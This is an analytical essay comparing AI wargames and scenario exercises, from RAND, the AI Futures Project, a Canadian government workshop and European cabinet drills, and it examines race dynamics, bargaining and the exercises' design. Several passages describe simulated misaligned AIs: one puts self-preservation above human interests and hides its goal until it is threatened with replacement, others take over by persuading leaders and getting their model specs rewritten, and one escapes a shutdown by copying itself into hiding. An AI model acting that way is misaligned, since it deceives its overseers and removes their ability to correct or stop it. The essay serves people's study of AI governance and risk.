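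Those players repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight, capture political processes and concentrate wealth in ways that destabilise democracy. This fear hardly features in Robot Insurgency. Players facing rogue agents saw the companies chiefly as a source of expertise. The two views can conflict in an emergency. If only one company can analyse the escaped AI, the government has little choice but to accept its help, and may find it harder to refuse the company's later requests.

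RAND recommends preparing for this with playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies, ranging from information-sharing to emergency intervention. It also recommends emergency fiscal measures that the government approves in advance and activates when job losses pass a threshold. A similar approach might work for the shutdowns in Robot Insurgency. Officials could agree beforehand what evidence would justify disconnecting a data centre, so that they wouldn't have to negotiate with its owner while the AI was spreading.

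### Accepting the risk beforehand

Players who want to cooperate after an AI escapes might still have chosen to race, even though racing led to the escape. Suppose a government values getting to AGI first at 50 and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 500. It thinks racing increases the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points. The expected loss from the extra risk is 0.05 × 500 = 25, so racing is worth 50 − 25 = 25, and the government races.

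Then AI agents escape. The government could reduce the damage from 500 to 300 by working with its rival. Doing so would cause it 20 in political harm, so cooperating leaves it 180 better off. It cooperates for that reason, although its caution and its opinion of its rival have not changed.

A second government has the same values but thinks racing adds 20 percentage points to the risk. The expected loss is then 100, so it refuses to race. If somebody else's AI escapes anyway, this government faces the same choice as the first and also cooperates. The two governments would therefore act the same way in a game that opens after the attack has begun, although only the first would have taken the risk of racing.

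Intelligence Rising covers the earlier decision whether to deploy, and no team in the 43 games delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. An unsafe system ended the game, so players didn't go on to manage the disaster together. Robot Insurgency starts at about that point. The same people could plausibly race in one exercise and cooperate in the other, so the two results don't contradict each other.

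The working-backwards discussions in Robot Insurgency come closer to the earlier decision, but the players already know that the AI escaped, so they don't face the uncertainty that makes the original choice difficult. A shutdown switch that seems essential to them might have looked like an expensive precaution to an official who put the danger at 5%.

None of the capabilities and playbooks that Smith and colleagues list would limit how fast anyone develops AI, and the plan to keep research going would help development continue. RAND was asking what the players needed to manage a crisis, so the list isn't strong evidence that they opposed limits. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), gives more space to prevention. It recommends better security for model weights and algorithms and a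 stronger safety culture among developers, both of which a country could adopt while still racing.

#### Whether fear of catastrophe is enough

RAND has also studied the earlier decision with mathematical models, which have no human players. Root extended his model of mutual sabotage between the United States and China to include risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and AI that doesn't do what its developers intended. He found that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

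RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* examines what would keep such cooperation going. In the model's first stage, each of two rival states decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, beyond what it needs for domestic reasons. In the second, until AGI arrives, the states repeatedly choose whether to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret. The researchers found that a state's fear of suffering from a catastrophe it causes deters some cheating, but that stopping a state from cheating simply to reach AGI first also requires a way to detect it.

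Suppose the first government in the example has signed an agreement to hold back. Cheating is worth 25 to it, even after allowing for the catastrophe. If there is a 60% chance that its rival will catch it and impose a penalty of 50, the expected penalty is 30. Cheating is then worth −5, so the government keeps its word.

Detection deters cheating less as AGI gets closer, because less time is left to punish a cheat. If the penalty falls from 50 to 20, its expected value is only 12, and cheating is worth 13. Fear of catastrophe hasn't changed, but it was never enough by itself. The researchers suggest that states may then need arrangements that tie what each receives after AGI to how it behaved before. They want states to develop these arrangements early, while the threat of detection and punishment can still support them. One possibility could be a promised share of AGI's benefits that a cheat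 would lose, although a state that expects to dominate everyone else might not care.

For such an agreement to work, a state must also be able to prove that it is complying, which it can't do if it doesn't know what its own companies are building. The players of Robot Insurgency had a similar problem when they tried to shut machines down without knowing which ones were in use. RAND recommends registers of computing power, licences, audits and incident reports to make a country's AI industry more visible. Some of these records could also help officials find a data centre they needed to isolate. But officials would have to start collecting them before an escape, and at that point a government that thinks the risk is only 5% may still prefer to race.

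## The AI Futures Project's exercise on superintelligence

In Robot Insurgency nobody played the AI agents, so they did only what RAND had written for them. In the exercise run by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI development, a person plays the AI, pursuing its goals and reacting to what the governments and companies do. Most sessions end with superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best people at almost every cognitive task. The same players may therefore have to decide whether to race while the danger is uncertain, and later what to do about an AI that is working against them.

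The project developed the exercise alongside AI 2027, a scenario it published in 2025. In the scenario, AI systems become better than human researchers at building AI, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The story has two endings, which depend mostly on what the American and Chinese governments and other powerful groups choose. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the project's director, describe the endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Players in the exercise can try to reach a different one.

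### How a session works

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, a session takes four hours and needs 8 to 14 people. The scenario begins in April 2027. An American company has just built a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy. Research is speeding up on both sides. At this point China has the same model but fewer chips to run it on, and this shortage matters a great deal.

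*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a 2025 request for a developer, lists roles including the US president, China and the head of a leading AI company. Some sessions add a White House chief of staff or a player for Europe. One person may also represent the AI safety community, the researchers and campaigners who try to prevent AI disasters. That player can offer arguments and expertise but has no army and presumably little computing power.

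Each round lasts 30 minutes and covers a few months. If a round covers three months, the players have only three rounds between April 2027 and the end of the year, when superhuman AI is due in the scenario. No player here could spend six game years on a treaty, as the American team did in the online game of Intelligence Rising. A president who takes one round to find out what the company has built uses a third of the available time.

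A facilitator from the project guides the session and decides what happens, but the public descriptions give few details of how. One person interested in the developer's job complained that they contained hardly any information about the mechanics. A player wished for a simulation that responded accurately to creative strategies, and felt limited by how quickly the game master had to make ad hoc calls. That session lasted more than six hours, so extra time evidently didn't solve the problem.

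Facilitators of any open-ended game have to judge whether actions succeed, and this is harder when the game includes a superintelligence. Someone deciding whether a blockade of Taiwan succeeds can draw on what people know about navies, but nobody has seen a superintelligence try to talk a president out of a treaty. The facilitator's view of what such a system could do may therefore determine the outcome.

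### A person as the AI

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals that people intend it to have. At the start of the exercise, the AI player rolls for its goals, which may be aligned, misaligned or a mixture of both, and then has to find a way to act on them. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, the facilitator rolls once at the end to decide whether a finished system is safe.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes taking part in the exercise in his June 2025 post *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. A dozen people sat around a conference table. The facilitator had given people roles with influence over AI, including the president, his chief of staff, and a representative of the AI safety community. The players drew on their own experience in fields such as AI and national security to pursue their characters' goals. They hoped to reach a peaceful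 ending, or at least to learn something if they didn't.

Adler, who played the AI, first rolled dice to determine its values, and the result was bad for the humans. The AI wasn't evil, but it would choose preserving itself over doing what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. It also became more capable every round, including at training still more powerful systems.

A goal like this is hard to detect because, as long as nobody threatens to switch the AI off, it can be honest and useful, just as an aligned system might be. The difference appears only when the two goals conflict, for instance because the company wants to replace the AI with a safer model, and by then it may be capable enough to resist. A player who rolled a murderous AI might reveal its goal in the first round by being too aggressive, whereas Adler's AI had good reason to cooperate at first.

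Adler also points out that he isn't a superintelligence. His plans were probably worse than those a real one would make, which would make the exercise too easy for the humans. It can also be too hard for them, because the facilitator may rule that the AI persuades a general even if the player can't say how, on the assumption that a superintelligence would find a way.

The odds on the dice also affect how often the humans lose. Suppose the AI draws dangerous goals in 60% of games, and the humans lose 80% of those games and none of the others, so they lose 48% of games overall. If the organisers cut the chance of dangerous goals to 20%, the humans lose only 16% of games, even though they play no better. We would therefore learn little about the players from even a careful count of human defeats unless we also knew the odds the organisers had set.

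### Plan A and Optimal China

The project has also run variants in which one government is unusually worried about AI and unusually competent. One participant published an account of playing in two of them. In a game similar to what the project calls "Plan A", the United States was the cautious power. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the cautious power was China, whose leaders considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other players acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily.

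Plan A is also the name of the project's second big scenario, released in July 2026. The *AI 2040* announcement calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the United States makes only good choices while everyone else behaves naturally, including by trying to thwart America when they have a reason to.

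The variant cast the American leaders as people who would seek a pause, so it is not surprising that they sought one in the first game. It is more interesting that China agreed and that the pause was enough to save the humans.

#### Why the leader can get a deal

The participant who played both games attributes their different endings to leverage. The United States has more computing power and more international influence. If talks fail, it can keep racing and will probably win, at some risk that AI takes over, while China will probably lose. China should therefore accept almost any American proposal for a pause that gives it a share in what AI eventually makes possible. But if China proposes the pause, it has nothing to offer an American government that is ahead and doesn't care about the risk.

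Suppose the whole future is worth 100, to be divided between the United States and China. Without a deal, the United States is certain to win the race unless AI takes over, in which case both countries get nothing. A pause removes the risk of an AI takeover. China gets nothing without a deal, so it gains from any share.

The American side compares its share of a deal with the value of racing. If it thinks the risk of a takeover is 40%, racing is worth 60, and it gains from any deal that gives it more than that. At a risk of 5%, racing is worth 95, so China would have to settle for less than 5. If American leaders ignore the risk, racing is worth 100 to them and no deal is better. China's fear of AI isn't part of this calculation, so it can make China ready to accept a bad deal without giving the Americans a reason to offer one.

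In the Plan A game, even economic partners such as Brazil would not support the Chinese team's counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In Optimal China, China's position would be difficult even if it were ahead in safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power.

The project's executive director agreed that China was in a difficult position but thought it could have played more aggressively. He wanted to try again with a Chinese team that pushed for a deal early on. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, so teams had little time for second attempts during play.

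His objection matters because each variant in this comparison was played only once. Leverage may explain the result, but so may a timid Chinese team, a stubborn American one, a different facilitator's ruling or the AI's goals. The AI in Optimal China wanted power, though within some ethical limits. If the AI in the Plan A game had kinder goals, the humans may have won partly because of a dice roll.

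Chance alone could easily produce this pattern. If AIs won half of all games no matter which government was cautious, a human win in one game and an AI win in the next would still happen a quarter of the time. A better test would run each variant, say, ten times, with the same AI goals in every run, and change only which government is cautious. Nine human wins in one set and one in the other would be hard to explain by chance.

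The argument about leverage is more convincing than the two results because it doesn't depend on them. A power that expects to win has less reason to compromise than one that expects to lose, and bargaining in other fields works in much the same way. The games don't establish whether the American advantage would be as large in reality, or whether a real China could make threats that none of the players thought of.

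#### How the AIs won

Persuasion was the AIs' most important tool in Optimal China. The participant concluded that an AI could effectively take over through persuasion early in the game, when it was very persuasive but not yet superhuman. Once AIs are capable enough, every important decision-maker needs an AI adviser to keep up with rivals who have one. A misaligned AI can then give each side advice that serves the AI's own goals, and exploit any conflict among the humans.

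An AI's ability to persuade people can also cause problems when the AI starts out obedient. The AIs in this game had several goals, including following a "model spec", a document in which a company sets out how its AI should behave. The players used OpenAI's real one. People whom an AI has influenced may rewrite its spec to suit the AI's values. Each new version of the AI could then obey its instructions while those instructions drifted further from what anyone had originally wanted.

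In the game, American companies tested their AIs for misalignment, but they mainly looked for outrageous actions that this AI would never have taken. The participant didn't know of any good real-world tests for a desire for power or for dangerous persuasiveness. Testing for a desire for power would require a convincing situation in which an AI could gain it, which is difficult to build. The lack of tests is perhaps a more useful finding than how the game ended, since researchers can work on them whether or not the game was realistic.

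The participant was less sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games. This is a serious doubt, because the games' outcomes depended heavily on persuasion. A facilitator who thought presidents were harder to persuade could have produced a very different game.

During a struggle for control of an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the system prompt, the standing instructions an AI receives before it starts work. AIs with different system prompts often came into conflict, even when the same player was running them.

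Later, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip factories even more important. If Taiwan adds 2 units a month to a world total of 100, its monthly output is 2% of the total, but once missiles destroy 80 of those units, the same output is 10% of what remains. An attack meant to slow AI down can therefore increase the reward for seizing the factories.

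#### One AI or many

A reader of the account objected that the real world would probably have thousands or millions of AIs with different goals, because much of what an AI tries to do comes from its instructions. The director replied that the game did have that many, but a few controlled most of the resources. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres all worked towards the company's goals. They made up about 20% of the AI population at first, and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest groups had about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people.

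This is a reasonable simplification if one company stays well ahead. But the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) replaces the single dominant American company of AI 2027 with three, two of which are only a month behind the leader. In a game that started from that scenario, a misaligned AI would have to deal with other AIs as well as humans, and it isn't obvious which side that would help.

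### A shutdown that came too late

Another session based on AI 2027 took place in Washington, with well-known AI thinkers and current or former government figures. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant's account, doesn't identify who organised it. The AI went rogue in a way nobody could miss. The players lost even though they agreed to shut AI down internationally and unplugged all the servers.

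The lockdown took a few months of game time. By then a very capable AI had copied itself to a few computers and gone into hiding. The players had also switched off every other AI that might have been able to compete with it. They thought they had plenty of time to build systems they understood.

This is what the players of Robot Insurgency feared when they asked whether a coordinated shutdown was feasible. RAND's script never resolved the question. The players in Washington did attempt a shutdown, but they didn't play out the ending either. At the end, they largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and find some way to expand. The defeat was their forecast, so a group that thought superintelligence less capable might have looked at the same few computers and declared victory.

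The comparison with the Plan A game is still suggestive. Both groups got the international cooperation that players of these exercises usually fail to get, but the Plan A players paused before any AI escaped, while the Washington players acted only after a warning that everybody could see. If the Washington players were right about the hidden AI, being willing to cooperate only after a disaster isn't enough.

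### What the organisers report about outcomes

The AI Futures Project says it has run more than 30 sessions. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as journalists and congressional staffers. Its list includes no other government players, such as ministers, military officers or White House officials. The researchers are unusually well placed to say how an AI company would behave, but like most players of Intelligence Rising, they have to guess how a cabinet would.

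The organisers describe the outcomes without giving numbers. Most sessions end with superintelligence. Sometimes the governments pay too little attention and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some sessions and is misaligned in others. Cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few sessions have escalated to a third world war.

The variation in endings matters because a facilitator who always steered the game towards the same disaster would be running a demonstration. But the endings could be described as varied whether humans kept control in, say, 5 games out of 30 or 20. There is also no record of how often players agreed to a pause or how often someone broke one, which would be the most useful comparison with the 43 games of Intelligence Rising.

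Sentient Futures, a separate organisation that works for the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, has adapted the exercise to its own subject. Its *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how it ran the AI 2027 exercise once unchanged, then adapted it twice to test whether animal campaigners' strategies would survive rapid progress in AI. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played the second adaptation in Warsaw in September 2025, with three hours for four rounds of a scenario about Chinese chicken farms that use AI.

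Both adapted games ended with the United States and China escalating towards war. In Warsaw the two countries agreed to pause AI, but the agreement soon collapsed. The organisers would like to require more actions to be about animals next time, because the players spent so many on the AI race.

The race took over a game that was supposed to be about something else. Perhaps it would do the same in real politics, but the game's design could also explain the result. The organisers had played the original exercise first and kept its structure, and an announcement halfway through that American companies had built AGI would draw most players' attention to the race. Sentient Futures itself warns that the game was only as good as the players' ability to think like their characters. Animal campaigners are clearly at a disadvantage when they have to think like presidents.

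### Does the scenario assume its conclusion?

A sceptic can say that these games show very little. If the organisers decide beforehand that AI will improve rapidly on a set schedule and may turn against people, players can be expected to find the future frightening.

The AI Futures Project starts the exercise in April 2027 because it considers this the last point in the scenario that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before somebody builds an automated research engineer, and that no AI company's security will soon be good enough to stop China. It also expects the race to tighten. After April 2027, it expects major governments to consider extreme moves, which the exercise is meant to explore.

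These reasons support the exercise's starting position much better than its pace afterwards. If April 2027 is the last moment the organisers can predict with any confidence, then the months after it are, by their own account, more speculative. Yet during those months the AI's abilities in the exercise grow at the speed forecast in AI 2027. Most sessions end in superintelligence mainly because of this schedule.

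The organisers chose the schedule carefully. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* points to separate supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, AI goals and security, and credits them with making the scenario a research-backed contribution rather than just a cool story. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the organisers say they aimed to predict accurately. They wrote the scenario one period at a time without a particular ending in mind, then discarded it and started again. This is a good defence against the charge that they started from a catastrophic ending and worked backwards, though a careful procedure can still produce a wrong forecast.

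In November 2025, the AI Futures Project clarified that it had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but that its median estimates were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 18% to 2028 and less than 18% to each later year. 2027 is then the most likely year, but the median is after 2028 because there is a 57% chance that AGI arrives after that year. In AI 2040, the project put superintelligence in 2030 if nobody acts to delay it.

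If two years had passed between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, players with three-month rounds would have had eight rounds instead of three. The Chinese team in Optimal China might then have had time to look for allies or catch up in computing power, and the safety community might have developed the missing tests. The failure of diplomacy in that game is therefore evidence about fast transitions and may not apply to slower ones.

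Dice determine the AI's goals and can produce an aligned system, so the exercise doesn't take for granted that the AI will be dangerous. Adler says the organisers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, and he agrees. On that view, choosing the goals at random is a fair way to represent the players' uncertainty. Someone who thinks alignment is mostly solved could keep the rules but make an aligned system more likely. It would be interesting to see whether players who knew about the change took fewer precautions.

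The exercise and the scenario also aren't independent. More than a dozen earlier exercises with hundreds of people informed AI 2027, which is now the starting point for new ones. If players steal model weights or attack Taiwan, as earlier players did, this partly confirms that people who think about AI have similar expectations. It is weaker evidence for AI 2027 than a matching forecast by people who had never met its authors or read their work.

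Plan A has drawn the opposite complaint. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. This would be a strong criticism of a forecast, but the project offers Plan A as a recommendation. Lawfare's podcast describes the underlying method as "scenario scrutiny", testing a policy proposal by working out in detail how it might go in practice. A game with an unrealistically wise president can help test the plan. If even that president had failed to get a pause, or the pause had failed to protect anyone, the plan would be in doubt regardless of whether such a president could be elected.

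The project hopes to put a version of the exercise online, with language models playing the other characters so that nobody has to facilitate. Its eventual goal, according to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, is for millions of people to play and better understand the dynamics and risks. The project could then run Optimal China hundreds of times with the AI's goals held fixed, which would settle whether the one defeat was typical. But language models would make most of the decisions, including those of the American president who turns China down.

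## Exercises in Canada and Europe

In the AI Futures Project's Optimal China game, even the world's second AI power couldn't get a deal, because it had too little to offer the leader. Canada and European countries have even less to offer, and none of them is likely to reach AGI first. Their governments have to decide how to respond to a race they may not be able to stop. At a workshop in Ottawa, participants wanted emergency plans and international agreements, and some wanted the United States to win. In three European exercises, senior officials found that they depended on an AI company even though their own government had funded it.

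### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted the workshop on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people from government, academia and business took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and AI industry representatives.

In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe group discussions of written scenarios and mention no assigned roles, moves or adjudication. The event was therefore a scenario workshop, not a tabletop exercise in the usual sense. Nobody had to decide whether to race, sign a treaty or cheat, so the discussions show what participants feared and wanted, but not what they would do under pressure. Participants also never had to choose between their recommendations, whereas a team in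 Intelligence Rising gets only two policy actions a turn.

The organisers combined five possible rates of AI progress up to 2030, two levels of human control over AI and three possibilities for how many developers lead the field. This gave 30 combinations, from which they picked five scenarios. They preferred extreme and neglected futures to likely ones. They doubted, for example, that anyone could control a superintelligence built by 2030, but included scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. Two of the five scenarios came in two versions, which made seven discussions:

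| Scenario for 2030 | What participants feared | What they recommended |
|---|---|---|
| AI has barely improved since 2026 | Foreign interference through AI companies, shared systems that all fail together, adopting AI too slowly | Better coordination within government, keeping skilled staff, sharing information with companies and allies |
| AI is just short of AGI | Loss of human expertise, weaker democracy, middle powers caught between rival blocs | Adaptable laws, licences for AI developers, incident reports like those in aviation |
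| Several companies control superintelligences | Corporate rivalry, poor oversight, sudden nationalisation | Antitrust measures, agreements in advance about nationalisation |
| The US and China each control one | Arms race, cyberwar, annexation of territory, pre-emptive attacks | Carefully designed export controls, information-sharing between the rivals, verification |
| Only the US has one | Nuclear strikes, a coup, one group's values imposed for good | Emergency plans, new international bodies, sanctions on whoever controls it |
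| Only China has one | World war, annexation of Taiwan, total surveillance | Pressure from a coalition of countries, talks about open-source access |
| A superintelligence escapes control | Human extinction or enslavement, starvation caused by desperate countermeasures | Agreements to prevent it, research on control, stockpiles and offline backups |

One participant said at the end of the day that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence "in fewest hands", though the participants didn't vote on which was worst. The group discussing an escaped superintelligence concluded that no benefit from AI could justify risking humanity's future, but admitted that competition between countries might push development forward anyway.

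### An American or a Chinese winner

Participants who discussed a single American superintelligence expected many people to have paid access to it and the chief executive of one company to have ultimate control. Several thought the main risk was nuclear war, because an adversary might attack before the gap in power became too big, or the United States might use its new advantage to eliminate its enemies. Some thought those in power in the United States might fight over the system, perhaps through a military coup.

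They still debated the possible benefits. Some thought a superintelligence could solve most of the world's problems, while others replied that many problems persist because of a lack of political will, not a lack of good ideas. Participants identified no benefits of a Chinese superintelligence, and some called it the worst thing that could possibly happen, or even the end of the world.

The written scenario describes the American and Chinese versions in the same neutral terms, so this difference came largely from the participants. Several reasoned that the United States is Canada's ally and shares its values. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some said it was pragmatic to hope to be on good terms with the Americans.

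A country that can't win the race can still hope for an American winner, but this leaves Canada with little protection if the hope proves false. An alliance with the American government doesn't bind a chief executive who has become more powerful than that government, or a faction that has seized it. Nor would it protect Canada from a nuclear war that another country started to stop the United States. The participants who discussed American control identified all these dangers, so the case for an American winner depends mainly on China being worse.

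The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it. Readers therefore can't tell whether the harshest remarks about China came from intelligence officials or from people with no part in Canadian policy. The two discussions may also have had different participants, which could explain some of the contrast.

### Few hands or many

Spreading superintelligence among many developers would make it harder for one company or country to rule everyone else, but it would increase the risk of an escape. If each developer had an independent 5% chance of losing control of its system, the chance of at least one escape among ten developers would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

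Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that several governments, including rival military powers, could share control without creating more systems by jointly running a single superintelligence through an international organisation. If one member tried to seize it, the others could threaten to retaliate. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that this might protect even the citizens of established democracies better than national checks and balances, which could fail if the same person controlled both the most powerful AI and the armed forces.

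Such an organisation would appeal to Canada, which could have a say in how the system was used without building its own. But the threat of retaliation works only while the other members' forces could survive an attack planned by a superintelligence. A country that expects to win the race alone also has little reason to join.

The organisers listed a jointly controlled superintelligence as one version of the single-system scenario, but they reported discussion only of the American and Chinese versions. The workshop therefore provides little evidence on whether Canadian officials would prefer joint control to an American victory, although that is one of the most important choices a country in Canada's position might face.

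### What a country outside the lead can do

The discussions produced no recommendation that Canada build its own superintelligence. In a Canadian policy commentary that cites the Ottawa exercise, the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026) argues that Canada should still plan for AGI, and that the objection that somebody else will build it "has the logic backwards". A country can suffer from a cyberattack, a war or a collapse in employment caused by AI that it didn't build, and it has fewer chances to prevent these harms at the source.

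Canada could carry out some of the recommendations alone. Participants suggested an "AI mission office" and protection for whistleblowers. They also wanted the government to designate some laboratories as critical infrastructure, so that the laboratories could share information about national security, and proposed archives that would survive the loss of digital networks. One participant compared such preparations to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams or deliveries. An archive built in case an AI escapes would be just as useful after an ordinary cyberattack.

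Other proposals need the cooperation of the countries that lead in AI. Participants wanted international monitoring of AI capabilities, with agreed measurements and responses that begin when a system crosses a threshold. Cass-Beggs and da Mota go further and recommend that nobody develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified body has judged the risk to the world tolerable. Canada could enforce such a ban only within its own borders.

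If Washington and Beijing won't cooperate yet, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to prepare agreements that the two could join later. They point out that the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine all made policies acceptable that had seemed politically impossible. If there were a 20% chance that a frightening accident would make both powers want a treaty, and having the technical work ready raised their chance of finishing one in time from 30% to 60%, the preparation would add six percentage points to the chance of a treaty (0.2 × 0.3). This could matter a lot if the treaty prevented a catastrophe, but the preparation would do nothing in the 80% of cases where the powers never want a treaty.

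Cass-Beggs, one of the organisers, directs a CIGI initiative to advance the international governance of AI, and participants received a background paper on the scenarios before the workshop. A general call for cooperation is therefore roughly what one would expect. The participants' more specific ideas are better evidence of their own thinking. One such idea was to use simpler AI systems to check compliance between countries that don't trust each other, even during a conflict.

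The main recommendation is that governments start preparing for the possibility that AGI or superintelligence arrives within five years. This isn't a forecast, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota say it would be irresponsible to have no plans even if the chance were only 5%.

### Europe's choice between dependence and decline

European countries have more people and money than Canada but are also well behind the leaders. RAND's *Is Europe prepared for AGI?* (2026) says Europe has 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and models that are 6 to 12 months behind the best. On present trends, the European Union and its members may have to choose between depending heavily on foreign AI and becoming economically and strategically marginal. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) calls for a preparedness plan to avoid this.

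Building a model as good as the American one would solve only part of Europe's problem. If Europe had only 5% of the world's computing power, it could run about one in twenty of the world's AI workers on its own machines. It would have to rent the rest of its AI workers from abroad, so a foreign government or company could cut off much of its workforce.

The Ottawa participants worried that a country that adopts AI too slowly would become poorer and weaker than its competitors. They also worried that a country that adopts it too thoroughly might forget how to do the work without it, and would then have no fallback if a foreign supplier withdrew the system or used it to interfere. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that any country could keep to a sensible middle course alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious competitors. They suggest that countries agree on common limits.

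RAND used its 17 European games in 2025 and 2026 to identify the capabilities and response plans Europe would need if AGI advanced faster than governments could regulate it. The total includes any game with a European scenario, even if Americans played it in Washington, so the games can't be taken as 17 groups of Europeans deciding how closely to follow the United States.

#### Three cabinets and a national champion

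RAND Europe also ran three exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. It developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Shamir and colleagues describe these exercises in more detail. Each had 15 to 20 officials, for a total of 45 to 60, far more than the number who played Robot Insurgency. Unlike the participants in Ottawa, these officials were given roles, as members of a cabinet facing a crisis over two turns.

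The crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model whose developer the state had publicly backed and funded. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer would force the cabinet to admit that its oversight had failed, and would damage a company it considered a strategic asset. The cabinet also had no reliable way of its own to assess the model, so it had to rely on the developer's possibly biased account of the risks.

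A European champion might free a government from dependence on an American company, but the government could still depend on the domestic company for information and be reluctant to confront it. The officials wanted independent experts who could evaluate AI models. They also saw public funding and government contracts as ways to make developers share more information. A European government could use both more easily with a company at home than with one in California.

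In the second turn, a competitor released a model that was just as capable, had few safety constraints and was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it. The cabinet's influence over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use, because criminals could switch models. Even a government with good control over its own leading AI developer would have needed other countries' help or much stronger defences.

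The officials disagreed about whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Wider sharing would help more countries protect themselves, but might reveal what a government knew and how it had found out. They also thought international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and wanted arrangements that could start quickly.

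They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, so one of their priorities was to agree in advance on thresholds for declaring one. A government might decide, for instance, that an AI-enabled attack becomes a national crisis once it has closed three hospitals for a day. Officials could then respond without first debating whether the attack qualifies.

European officials in these exercises wanted their own technical expertise and faster international cooperation, even in a crisis much smaller than a race to AGI. Since the exercises were about criminals misusing AI, they can't show whether these officials would support a pause on AGI or follow Washington in a race with China.

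### What governments don't publish

The Ottawa workshop and the three European exercises are unusual because governments took part and the public can read about the results. Officials have kept other exercises secret, including those Jake Sullivan led in the White House Situation Room. Outsiders don't know how many official exercises there have been, so they can't tell what share they have seen.

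RAND publishes a lot, but its eight reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, the AI-generated virus, Societal Warfare, economic disruption, loss of control and the European games probably cover no more than about half of its simulations. The reports cover 102 runs, counting twice any run that appears in two reports, and RAND says on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page that it has run "hundreds". It may have described other runs elsewhere.

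The exercises that governments agree to publish may also make officials look more cautious and cooperative than they are in private. A government can release a recommendation to prepare earlier and cooperate more without embarrassing anyone. It would have much less reason to release an account of its ministers deciding to sabotage a Chinese data centre, or to abandon an ally to stay close to Washington.

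## How the rules of a game steer its players' choices

How often players race in these exercises is a poor measure of what people want, because the rules also influence their choices. A team in Intelligence Rising can win by getting to AGI first, while players in RAND's Day After games only advise a president and have no way to win. Two people with the same views about AI might therefore make opposite choices in the two exercises.

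### The exercises side by side

In this table, the Day After column covers Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, and the last column covers the cabinets in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

| | Intelligence Rising | RAND's Day After games | AI Futures Project | Ottawa workshop | RAND Europe's cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live opponent | Yes, rival states and companies | No | Yes, including a player for the AI | No | No |
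| Victory condition | A lasting three-point lead, or safe AGI or CAIS | None | None set; players pursue their characters' goals | None | None |
| Roles | Leaders of states and AI companies | Advisers to the US president | President, China, company head, AI and others | None | Cabinet members |
| Time pressure | About four hours; two policy actions per two-year turn | Two hours, two turns, crisis already under way | Four hours; half-hour rounds covering a few months each | One day of discussion, no moves | Two turns during a wave of cyberattacks |
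| How catastrophe is decided | Dice roll for safety, or global stability at zero | Script | Dice set the AI's goals; play and rulings do the rest | Written into some scenarios | Script |
| Who played | Mostly students, trainees and researchers | Officials, former officials and analysts | AI researchers, journalists, congressional staff | About 30 people from government, academia and business | 45 to 60 senior officials |
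| What is recorded | Facilitators' memories, with forms for 17 of 43 games | Notes on issues, capabilities and playbooks | General outcomes and some players' accounts | Summary of fears and recommendations | Summary of priorities |

The exercises differ in many ways, so if players of Intelligence Rising race more than players of the Day After games, the reason could be the live opponents, the victory conditions, the younger players or the scenario.

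### Where players agreed and differed

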